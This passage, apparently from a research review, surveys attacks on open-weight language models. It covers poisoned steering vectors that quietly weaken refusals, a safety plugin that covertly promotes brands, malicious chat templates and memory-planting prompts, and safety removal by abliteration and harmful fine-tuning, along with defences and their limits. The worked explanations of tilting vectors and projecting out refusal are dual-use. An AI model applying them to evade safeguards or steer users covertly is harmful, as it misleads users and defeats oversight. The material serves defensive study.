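In experiments on small open-weight models, a shared steering vector could have its labeled effect and also weaken refusals or promote a product. The side effects in the last section were mostly accidental, but two studies from 2026 tested side effects that a supplier adds on purpose.

### How small word changes tilt a vector

Aidakhmetov and colleagues poisoned the example texts from which a user computes a vector. For example, the last section's hypothetical model refuses whenever the first number in its state is above 2. Suppose its average state is (3, 7) for texts with bullet points and (3, 5) for texts without them. The vector is the difference, (0, 2), which changes only the formatting. A supplier then rewords the texts slightly, so that the average first number falls by 0.6 for texts with bullet points and rises by 0.6 for the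 others. The averages become (2.4, 7) and (3.6, 5), and the vector becomes (−1.2, 2).

With the clean vector, the model still refuses a harmful request that starts at (3, 4). The poisoned vector lowers the refusal value to 1.8, so the model complies. A harmless request might start at (1, 4) and move to (−0.2, 6), but the model would have answered it anyway, so the only change the user sees is the bullet points.

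The poisoned vector in this example is 17% longer than the clean one, and its cosine similarity to the reversed refusal direction is 0.51 instead of 0. The real vectors changed by similar amounts. In seven of eight cases, the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. The clean vectors were nearly at right angles to the reversed refusal direction, with similarities between -0.10 and 0.10, and poisoning raised these to between 0.22 and 0.59.

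### The poisoned-dataset experiment

Aidakhmetov and colleagues used eight model–effect pairs, combining two models (Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) with four harmless effects (answers in Spanish, in French, in lower case and with bold formatting). Each dataset contained 20 requests, with and without an instruction asking for the effect. An automated search replaced other words in these texts with similar ones and kept the changes that turned the vector furthest against refusal while the text still read naturally.

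The search changed about 120 tokens per dataset, or 6% of those it was allowed to change. It typically replaced words with close synonyms, such as "letter" with "message" and "short" with "concise", though a few changes were clumsier, such as "recipe" to "receipt". One run took about ten minutes on a single graphics card. Aidakhmetov and colleagues ran the search three times for each pair, with different random seeds, and averaged the results.

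They then tested the vectors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote and counted incoherent ones as safe. With the poisoned vectors, the steered models answered 20% to 55% of the harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors at the same strength. The clean comparison matters because untampered vectors can also make attacks easier, as Li and colleagues found. With clean vectors, the models answered less than 11% of the harmful requests in seven of the eight pairs. The exception was lower case on Gemma, where the model answered 25% with the clean vector.

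A larger tilt generally did more damage, as four of the pairs show:

| Model and advertised effect | Rise in similarity to the reversed refusal direction | Rise in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Spanish | 0.35 | 19 points |
| Gemma, bold | 0.37 | 25 points |
| Llama, bold | 0.49 | 44 points |
| Llama, lower case | 0.47 | 51 points |

The highest rate, 55% for lower case on Llama, is also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 13 points across seeds. The rates in general may be slightly high because Aidakhmetov and colleagues assumed that the supplier recommends the strength that produces the most harmful answers without spoiling the advertised effect, and they mention no separate set of requests for choosing that strength.

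In these tests, the vector was applied only while the model read the prompt. Two of the poisoned vectors also worked when applied at a lower strength throughout the answer. Attack success rose from 2% with the clean vector to 43% with the poisoned one for Spanish on Gemma, and from 6% to 40% for lower case on Llama.

### How much of a dataset does an attacker have to change?

An earlier study suggests that steering is fairly resistant to bad data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built each vector from 800 pairs of texts and corrupted a growing share of the examples in datasets for traits such as power seeking. Steering mostly kept working until the corrupted share passed 10% to 20%.

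The effect depends on the kind of corruption. Suppose that a clean dataset gives the vector v, and that someone swaps the labels "with the trait" and "without it" in a share f of the pairs. The swapped pairs now pull the other way, so the result is roughly

(1 − f)v − f·v = (1 − 2f)v

With a fifth of the labels wrong, the vector keeps its direction and 60% of its length, and the user can compensate by raising the strength. An attacker does better by replacing those pairs with examples of another trait, whose own vector is u. The result is then

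(1 − f)v + f·u

If v is (0, 2), u is (−3, 0) and f is 0.2, the vector becomes (−0.6, 1.6), which now pushes against refusal. In the experiments, this coordinated corruption had the strongest effect and could add an unwanted second behaviour. When the two traits were closely related, it sometimes also improved the advertised trait.

Anderson and colleagues replaced whole examples, which someone reading the dataset might notice. Aidakhmetov and colleagues allowed at most five changes per text, so their search must have altered at least 24 of the 40 texts in a typical dataset, each only slightly. Counting the visibly wrong examples is therefore a poor way to judge whether a dataset is safe.

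### Why three checks missed the problem

The careful user described earlier recomputes the vector, tries it on harmless requests and reads the texts. Recomputing the vector would expose a supplier whose published vector didn't match the texts, but not one who had altered the texts before computing it.

In tests on harmless requests, the poisoned vector produced the advertised effect about as often as the clean one in six of the eight pairs, with rates within 7 percentage points of each other. In the other two pairs it did so more often, by 11 points for Spanish on Gemma and 8 points for lower case on Llama, so a user comparing the two vectors might have preferred the poisoned one. Testing on harmless requests would have stopped only the lower-case vector on Gemma, where even the clean version produced lower case in just 14% of answers. Aidakhmetov and colleagues leave that pair out of their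 claim that the attack is hard to notice.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to flag anything harmful or tampered with, as a test of whether a careful reader would object to the texts. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control set and none of the 320 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 altered ones. Eleven of those 17 came from a single request to explain a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the search had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender". The judge was reacting to this accidental wording and not to the tilt, which appears only in the target model's internal states, which the judge could not see.

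The judge may be more useful than its rate of 17 flags in 960 texts suggests, because the texts came from 24 poisoned datasets and a cautious user might reject a whole dataset after one flag. If every flag fell in a different dataset, the judge would have flagged text from 17 of the 24, though the real number is probably lower. Aidakhmetov and colleagues don't regard the judge as a security barrier, because a supplier can run the same check before publishing.

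None of the three checks tests the steered model on harmful requests. If a vector makes a model answer 20% of harmful requests, ten randomly chosen harmful requests will produce at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Aidakhmetov and colleagues therefore recommend testing shared vectors on both harmful and harmless requests.

Such a test covers only the conditions in which someone runs it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave this way and was not studying attacks, but his results mean that a vector that passes at the recommended strength could behave differently at another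 strength or alongside a second vector.

### A safety plugin that promotes brands

Yan and colleagues, who also audited the eight steering libraries, built a plugin that would pass a test on harmful requests. It makes the model refuse more of them, and it also promotes a brand when someone asks for shopping advice. The plugin contains two vectors and a small controller that chooses between them:

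new state = old state + α · (g · v_brand + (1 − g) · v_refusal)

Here g is 1 if the controller detects a shopping question and 0 otherwise. InferAligner's similar gate only switches a safety vector on or off. Yan and colleagues computed the refusal vector as the usual difference of averages, and trained the brand vector to make the model name the brand, speak well of it and avoid its competitors.

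They tested the plugin on five models with six brands: Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Nike, Adidas, Tesla and Mercedes. The table shows how often answers to neutral consumer questions named the brand, averaged over the six, and how often the models refused harmful requests.

| Model | Names the brand: no plugin | Names the brand: with plugin | Refuses harmful requests: no plugin | Refuses harmful requests: with plugin |
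|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 81% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 77% | 92% | 96% |

The plugin improves safety as advertised, most clearly on Mistral 7B. In one comparison, the model refused 100% of harmful requests with this plugin, against 94% and 92% with two plugins designed only for safety. The gap is just a few answers, but a user who chose a plugin by its refusal rate would have picked the malicious one. Testing it on harmful requests, the obvious safeguard against a poisoned dataset, would only make that user more confident. To discover the promotion, the user would have to suspect it, ask many shopping questions with and without the plugin, and compare the answers.

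The brand vectors alone reduced safety in some models. The Coca-Cola vector cut refusals in Llama 3.2 3B from 74% to 28%, and the Nike vector cut them in Qwen 2.5 14B from 92% to 44%. Refusals didn't change in Mistral or the smaller Qwen model. Using a brand vector and a refusal vector one at a time solved the problem, but when they were added together, refusal rates reached only 56% to 68%.

### What counted as a successful promotion

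Yan and colleagues count an answer as a success if it merely names the brand, and they report success rates of up to 97.8%. Without the plugin, the models already named the brand in 4% to 60% of answers, depending on the brand and the model. The 97.8% is for Coca-Cola on Llama 3.1 8B, up from 26.7% without the plugin. Their detailed results also include a rate of 100%, for Nike on the same model. If there were 45 questions per brand, as the percentages suggest, the two results differ by one answer.

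The increase is a better measure than the final rate. It ranged from 18 percentage points for Adidas on Qwen 2.5 14B to 87 for Mercedes on Llama 3.1 8B.

An answer can name a brand without recommending it. Yan and colleagues separately measured how many of the answers that named the brand were positive. Multiplying that rate by the rate at which answers named the brand gives the share of all answers that did so positively. This share rose from 11% to 93% for Coca-Cola on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 49% to 71% for Nike on Qwen 2.5 7B, which already praised Nike often. They don't report how often the answers left out competitors, and didn't test whether the advice changed what anyone bought.

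According to the formula, the plugin adds the refusal vector to every request that the controller doesn't treat as a shopping question, including harmless ones. Yan and colleagues report refusals only for safety-related questions, so they don't show how the plugin affects ordinary requests. If it also made a model refuse requests for recipes or homework help, users would soon remove it, however well it performed on harmful requests.

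### Would the attacks work on other models?

The largest model in either study has 14 billion parameters, and the largest in the poisoned-dataset experiment has 8 billion. Larger models may represent refusal differently, so the success rates may not apply to them.

Both attacks also require white-box access, so the supplier must be able to read the target model's internal states while preparing the vector. This is usually possible because people mostly apply steering vectors to open-weight models, which the supplier can download too. The requirement is a bigger obstacle for someone who shares only a dataset, because each user may compute a vector for a different model. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test whether texts altered to tilt one model's vector would tilt another's.

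### Has anyone used a poisoned vector?

News and web searches up to early December 2026 found no report of a poisoned steering vector in real use. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a victim would see the promised behaviour and might never look for anything else. But few people share vectors compared with whole models, so attackers may have had little reason to try.

Attackers have tampered with other parts of shared models. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since one person can download a file several times. All five repositories used GGUF, a format llama.cpp also uses to store steering vectors.

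Two of the files contained a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The attackers also altered the chat templates, small programs that turn a conversation into the model's input text. In the templates of these two files, they put an instruction for the model to begin its answers with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. They added this instruction only after uploading the files, so an early check of the template would have missed it. The other three templates contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Like a steering vector, a chat template changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

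Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a report on a German technology site. But one of the files was still available from Ollama, another distribution service, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it by its hash, which only works for files already known to be malicious. At least four of the five repositories had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, so the attackers were targeting people who wanted fewer refusals.

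Covert promotion is also happening by a different route. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant instructions in the memory of AI assistants. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opened an assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Microsoft counted only attempts and notes that their effect varied between assistants. All the companies were legitimate businesses, in fields that included health and finance, so the commercial motive that Yan and colleagues assume for their supplier is realistic.

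## Which defences work, and against whom?

Someone who downloads a steering vector in good faith is the easiest to protect, because they want the intended behaviour and control the computer that runs the model. A hosting company can also protect itself by limiting what customers can change or see. Operators who misuse their own copy of a model are much harder to stop, because any defence has to run on a machine they control.

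### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a supplier computes its hash and combines the hash with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the file. If an intruder replaces a vector on a sharing site, the check fails. A hash alone protects less, because an intruder who can replace the file can often replace a hash published beside it.

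A signature check covers only what the supplier signed. Suppose a company signs the vector (0, 2) but keeps its strength in a separate, unsigned settings file. An intruder who changes the strength from 1 to −1 reverses the vector's effect, and the signature is still valid. Checking the weights has the same gap. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) considers an adversary who suppresses refusals by editing the model's internal state as it runs, which leaves the weights on disk unchanged. A company worried about intruders should therefore sign the settings and the code that runs the model, along with the vector and the weights.

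Neither a signature nor a certificate like the one in Aidakhmetov and colleagues' study shows that a vector is harmless. Signatures are still useful against dishonest suppliers, because once one user discovers a malicious vector, a sharing site can withdraw everything signed with the same key.

### Removing the refusal component

Projection changes the vector itself. In the earlier example, projecting the refusal direction out of the formatting vector changed it from (−1.5, 2) to (0, 2), so the model still refused and still used bullet points. Li and colleagues project the direction out of only the vector, before adding it to the model's state. Projecting the direction out of the state would delete the model's own refusal signal, which is how abliteration works.

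Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried projection on the poisoned vectors from all eight of their model–effect pairs. It cut attack success by 9 to 51 percentage points and removed, on average, about 82% of the increase that poisoning had caused. In three pairs, the repaired vector was at least as safe as the clean one. The frequency of the advertised effect, such as answering in Spanish, changed by at most 9 points. Projection also made little difference to clean vectors, so a user could apply it to every download without checking which ones look suspicious.

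The test favoured the defence, however, because the defenders removed the same refusal direction that the attackers had tilted each vector against. An attacker who expected projection could tilt vectors against a different direction. In the earlier example of a model with a third number that also affected refusal, the vector (0, 2, −1.5) made the model comply, and projecting out the first number would leave that vector unchanged. Ordinary vectors also do harm that projection misses. In Li and Kasneci's tests, projection undid only 13% to 45% of the harm.

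A user can also reject any vector that points too strongly against refusal, instead of repairing it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this screen against an attacker who knew about it. They used the pair in which poisoning had worked best, lower case on Llama 3.1 8B, and reran the search for word changes while capping the vector's cosine similarity to the reversed refusal direction.

| Vector | Attack success |
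|---|---|
| Clean | 4.3% |
| Poisoned, no cap | 55% |
| Poisoned, similarity capped at 0.10 | 5.7% |
| Poisoned, similarity capped at 0.30 | 8.3% |

Under the 0.10 cap, the attacker regained only 3% of the original increase. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one pair, and the cap may have hindered the search. With a cap of 0.30, the search stopped at a similarity of 0.21, so a better search might have got closer to the limit and done more damage. The experiment also tested only the screen, with no attempt to defeat projection. Some harmful vectors would pass the screen without any effort from an attacker, since the autoencoder features that most weakened refusals in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments were almost at right angles to the refusal direction.

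Li and Kasneci's learned direction, which outperformed ordinary projection in their tests, is a broader repair. They trained it on plain harmful requests and three simple jailbreak templates, and it also worked against three automated jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Across the steering strengths and attacks they tried, attack success was at most 4.6 points higher than for the unsteered model. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

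That balance depends on two training constraints, one to preserve the vector's intended effect and one to protect harmless requests. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for one Llama vector, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points. The method takes more work than projection because users have to train a direction for their vector and supply suitable requests. It has also been tested only on ordinary trait vectors, and a vector that a supplier deliberately poisoned might be harder to defend against.

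### Hidden promotion needs a different defence

Projection would backfire against Yan and colleagues' malicious plugin, which strengthens refusals and promotes a brand. The plugin's safety vector is a harmful-minus-harmless average, which is a refusal direction, so projecting it out would remove most of the protection the user wanted and leave the brand vector in place.

Yan and colleagues propose Scrubbing, a defence that suppresses unusual changes to the model's internal state as the model runs and adjusts how that state moves from layer to layer. They report that it cut the success of brand promotion by 80% in the configuration they tested, without retraining or a list of known malicious files.

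The 80% figure is hard to interpret, because Yan and colleagues give neither a detailed procedure nor the results behind it. They count a promotion as successful if the answer names the brand. With the plugin, the five models named the brand in 75% to 94% of answers on average. Cutting those rates by 80% would leave 15% to 19%, but the same models named the brands in 29% to 37% of answers without the plugin. Perhaps the 80% refers to the increase, or to a brand that the models seldom mention on their own. Otherwise, Scrubbing must make a model avoid brands that it would normally name. A defence that suppresses unusual changes might also suppress useful steering, but Yan and colleagues don't report whether the plugin's extra refusals remain after Scrubbing.

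### Testing a vector before using it

Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend testing with both harmful and harmless requests. The less damage the user wants to be able to detect, the more harmful requests the test needs. If a vector makes a model answer 20% of harmful requests, 14 randomly chosen ones have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If the rate is 5%, the user needs 59 for the same chance.

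The user should run the same requests without the vector, since some models answer a few of them anyway. The test should also cover several kinds of harm, because a vector that weakens refusals about fraud may leave those about weapons intact. It should apply the vector at the strength that will be used in practice and include some simple jailbreaks, since steering often weakens safety by making them more effective.

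None of this would expose the brand plugin, so users should also compare steered and unsteered answers to the questions they plan to ask. A shop that plans to use the model for product advice has a reason to do this. Someone who wants help with code probably doesn't, but is also less likely to trigger the promotion.

### What a hosting company can restrict

A customer cannot switch off a defence that runs on the company's servers, so projection becomes compulsory if the company applies it to every vector that customers upload. Projection still misses the same things, though, and removing features by name has gaps of its own, as Goodfire's "brand identity" feature showed.

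Customers who steer a model through its token probabilities need the service to return them, so the company can defend against this by returning fewer or none. Qian and colleagues give a rough idea of what that would achieve. They compared success rates on two OpenAI models for their reversed reward, which needs the probabilities, and for an optimized string of characters added to the prompt, which doesn't.

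| Target | Requests | Reversed reward | Optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AdvBench | 75.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HarmBench | 59.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 15.5% | 8.5% |

Attackers who could no longer see the probabilities and used the string instead would lose about a third to nearly half of their successes. Withholding the probabilities also hurts honest customers who use them, for example, to adapt a model to recent events, as Liu and colleagues did.

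Qian and colleagues also tested their attack on open models against two filters that need little compute. One, a perplexity filter, blocks text whose perplexity is too high. It suits attacks that produce gibberish, such as the optimized string, whose successful answers had an average perplexity of 1,549 on Llama 3.1 8B. Answers under the reversed reward are far more fluent, and at moderate filter settings their attack kept what Qian and colleagues call a substantial success rate. The value of a perplexity filter can also vary by target model for the same attack: successful answers from Emulated Disalignment averaged 333 on Llama 3.1 8B but only 10 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

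The other filter, top-k restriction, lets the model choose only among its k most likely next tokens. This blocks a harmful opening if the safe model ranks it low enough. The reversed reward stayed effective unless the restriction was severe enough to reduce the variety of ordinary answers. One reason is that the attack already picks from a short list of likely tokens, so a mild restriction removes few of its options. The overlap between safe and unsafe models may also contribute. Zhao and colleagues found that, on Llama 2, the two shared about half of their ten most likely tokens even at the start of an answer.

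A separate model that checks answers for harmful content has an advantage over both filters, because its result depends only on the text, and steering the main model doesn't change how the checker behaves. Suppose a reversed signal raises the share of harmful answers from 2% to 80%, and the checker catches nine in ten of them. Then 8% of all answers would be harmful and still get through. This assumes that steered answers are as easy to recognize as any others. Automated judges also make mistakes, and the best one in Mu's comparison disagreed with people in about 8% of cases.

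If customers can steer the model through token probabilities, they assemble the answer on their own computers, so the company would have to check the text they send back as well as what leaves the server. A checker for harmful content will still let through a recommendation for running shoes, regardless of who steered the model to make it.

### Can a model notice that someone is steering it?

A model might protect itself if it could detect changes to its internal state. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether a vector had been added and what concept it represented. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. No model falsely reported an added vector on unsteered prompts.

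They then tested whether noticing a vector helped a model resist it. For each of 150 factual questions, they made a vector that pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the model gave that answer. The table shows averages over six vector strengths.

| Model | Vectors detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer: original model | Steered to the wrong answer: trained model |
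|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Every trained model was easier to steer than its original version, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This is partly because the trained models stayed fluent under strong steering and gave the intended wrong answer clearly. The same steering made the original models incoherent, and an incoherent reply doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's replies made no sense.

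The safety result is harder to explain away. After the training, Qwen 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1%. When steered with a vector that encouraged compliance, it complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original model at every steering strength tested.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa give two reasons. The model learned to turn an added vector into a verbal report, but nothing in that process cancels the vector's effect on the rest of the answer. The fine-tuning also damaged what the model had learned earlier, including its refusals. Gemma's score on a broad knowledge test, for instance, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. They compared each trained model with its original, so they can't separate the effect of learning to detect steering from the effect of fine-tuning in general. They suggest training models explicitly to answer correctly despite an added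 vector, and leave open whether a model can learn both this and detection.

A model's report that it is being steered could still alert a user or a hosting company, but not reliably. Models detected vectors that pointed in much the same direction as the usual difference of averages, but almost never detected vectors of the same length computed from the main patterns of variation in the data. Users of a poisoned vector already know that they are steering the model, so a report would help them only if the model named the hidden part.

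### Recovering without special training

Some models resist steering without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday subjects while a vector pushed them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and began again with a better answer. It visibly recovered like this in 3.8% of its responses, compared with under 1% for four smaller models.

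Adding an instruction to return to the subject after drifting raised the larger model's rate to 14.8%. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts succeeded no more often than before.

Much of this resistance seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that was already off topic, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections worked. Steering, which causes this kind of drift, also makes a model less able to recover from it. The steered model corrected itself in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections worked.

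A model can also detect an irrelevant topic more easily than a missing refusal. When it helps with a harmful request, it is still answering the question, so it may not detect an error. Stronger resistance to steering would make attacks harder, but it would also make protective steering harder, because the model cannot distinguish a malicious vector from a protective one.

### Hiding refusal from the operator

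Developers can also change a model's weights before release so that refusal is harder to remove at runtime. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) defends against operators who find the refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The method edits a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also trigger a large decoy signal at right angles to the refusal direction. The two averages then differ mostly by the decoy, so an operator who projects out that difference leaves most of the refusal mechanism in place.

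With Llama 3 8B, the decoys reduced the standard attack's success from 85% to 1.8%. They kept it below 10% in six model families, and each run of the procedure takes about two minutes on one graphics card. But an operator can remove the first direction, repeat the subtraction to find others, and then remove them all together. This repeated attack succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% against the best of the rival defences, which need more compute to train. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and has no copy of it from before the edit.

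Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looks at why so much of refusal lies along one direction in the first place. Models learn to refuse from examples that often open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", and each example pushes the internal state the same way. A quantity called stable rank measures roughly how many directions a set of changes is spread over. For the opening tokens of the training refusals, it equals

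stable rank = 1 / (share of examples with the most common opening token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 4 if four openings are equally common. In experiments on a model with 1 billion parameters, refusals with more varied openings were harder to remove by deleting a single direction. If this holds for larger models, varying the openings would be an easy precaution. It would presumably be less effective against an operator who deletes several directions.

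Building control into a model even earlier may not help against this attacker. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trained a model during pretraining so that its concepts could be steered. In tests on 50 concepts, subtracting a concept's direction from the model's internal state weakened this built-in control about as much as it weakened steering added later.

### Why operators can ignore most defences

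An operator who wants harmful answers can skip the signature check and the vector projection, and delete the output filter. Decoys and varied refusals are harder to bypass because they are part of the weights, but the operator has unlimited attempts and can measure each result. An older copy without the protection may still be in circulation.

Attested hardware could in principle leave the operator with little more control than a customer of a hosted service. The chip measures the software running on it and signs the result with a key that the operator cannot read. A developer could distribute encrypted weights and release the decryption key only to machines that prove they are running the approved model, steering signal and settings. This scheme cannot protect a model whose unencrypted weights are already public, because the operator can run them on an ordinary computer.

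## How easily can safety be removed from the weights?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can usually remove most of its refusals without losing much of its ability. They can train the model further on harmful requests with compliant answers (harmful fine-tuning), or they can edit the weights directly (abliteration). Developers have tried to make weights resistant to both methods, with limited success. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has been harder to undo, but it protects only against misuse that depends on specialist knowledge.

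### The two main routes

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers it trains on. In a very simple model of this, each training step on a compliant answer adds 1 − p to the log-odds of complying, where p is the current probability. A language model that complies one time in a hundred starts at log-odds of −4.6. The first steps add almost 1 each, and the probability of complying passes one half at the sixth step. If it complies one time in a thousand, that happens at the eighth step. Steps are largest when compliance is least likely, so firmer refusals delay the change very little. In a real network, different requests share the same weights, so training on some harmful requests also changes the answers to others.

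Abliteration builds the projection described earlier into the weights. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, give an edit equivalent to

new W = W − r rᵀ W

where W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. Suppose W has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 0), so that it turns the input (1, 2) into (3, 2). If r is (1, 0), the edit sets the first row to zero, and the same input gives (0, 2). This component can no longer write anything along r, whatever its input. Repeating the edit through the network produces a model that rarely refuses and runs in ordinary software.

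Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reports that removing safety from a model's weights requires a few hundred prompts and a single graphics card. Many operators don't need to do this themselves, because other people share their edited models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

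### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far, *TamperBench*, which applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight attacks fine-tune the model, including two that use harmless data to imitate accidental damage. The ninth disturbs the model's internal state while it runs. For each model and attack, they searched for the most harmful configuration that lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated answers from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (a compliant, specific and convincing reply).

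Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful answers gave an average of 0.82 across the models. The strongest attack, which also trains the model to respond to a jailbreak, averaged 0.84. Disturbing the internal state had comparatively little effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Even fine-tuning on harmless data left Llama 3 8B Instruct with an average of 0.35. A smaller test gave no sign that larger models resist attacks better. Harmful fine-tuning took Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

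The limit on lost ability makes these scores more believable. Without it, the search produced a version of Qwen3 8B that looked harmful, but its score on the knowledge test had dropped from 59% to 18%, so its advice would probably have been of little use.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models each, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack. A defence called Booster, once tuned, cut Qwen3 8B's score under light fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07. But under full-strength fine-tuning, both defences they tuned this way still left every model at 0.82 or higher. This may explain a discrepancy Casper and colleagues noticed in earlier research, where inventors often report that a defence resists thousands of training steps, but outside testers break even the best ones within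 several hundred.

### Fine-tuning through a company's interface

A company that sells fine-tuning keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can inspect the customer's data, reject a job or test the finished model. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) got past these checks in *Jailbreak-Tuning* and removed the safeguards from the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune.

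OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its deprecations list, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had stopped using their tuned models lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, which is due on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gives no reason in the notice, so the notice isn't evidence that it acted for safety reasons.

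### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers of open-weight models have to build in any resistance to safety removal before release. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examines two such defenses, TAR and SEAM.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack during training. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for a few steps and measures how strongly the copy now prefers those answers to refusals. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage next time. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights θ that minimize

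average harm after a simulated attack on θ + λ · change on ordinary text

where λ sets how much weight ordinary usefulness gets.

SEAM is designed so that training a model to give harmful answers also damages its general ability. Training computes a gradient, which lists how fast the model's error rises as each weight increases, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. SEAM adjusts the model so that its gradient for harmful answers opposes its gradient for ordinary ones. Suppose a model has two weights, its harmful gradient is (1, 0) and its ordinary gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). An attacker who moves the weights by (−0.1, 0) lowers the error on harmful answers by 0.1 but raises the error on ordinary text by 0.08. If the attacker continues, the model should comply with harmful requests more often but get worse at every task.

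Both methods are designed to stop attackers who train the model. Abliteration involves no training, and Kuo and colleagues tested whether it bypasses them. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. The table gives attack success rates, followed by pre-attack accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Safeguard | No attack | One edit, chosen in advance | Any of 96 edits | MMLU |
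|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | not reported | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% | 47.4% |

The figures for 96 edits count a request as answered if any of 96 differently edited models answered it, so they overstate what one edited model would do. This hardly matters for SEAM, because a single edit, chosen on other requests, already succeeded 58% of the time, but it matters a great deal for TAR, where one edit achieved almost nothing and the rise to 26% came from many attempts.

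TAR therefore looks like the better defence, but it produced a much less capable model, and a model that knows less can give less help with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a published TAR version of Llama 3 8B. Its worst-case score was about 0.76 instead of 0.88, but it scored only 18% on their knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

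TAR's advantage also depends on the judge. In a separate comparison on BeaverTails with a different judge, Kuo and colleagues found that abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests against TAR and 99% against the unprotected model. Their HarmBench results for TAR are inconsistent, at 33% in one table and 77% in another. The higher figure is more plausible, since five randomly chosen edits had already reached 52%. TAR did help against fine-tuning, reducing the attack's success rate from 76.6% to 50.4%, while SEAM reduced it only to 73.4%.

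### Defences against abliteration

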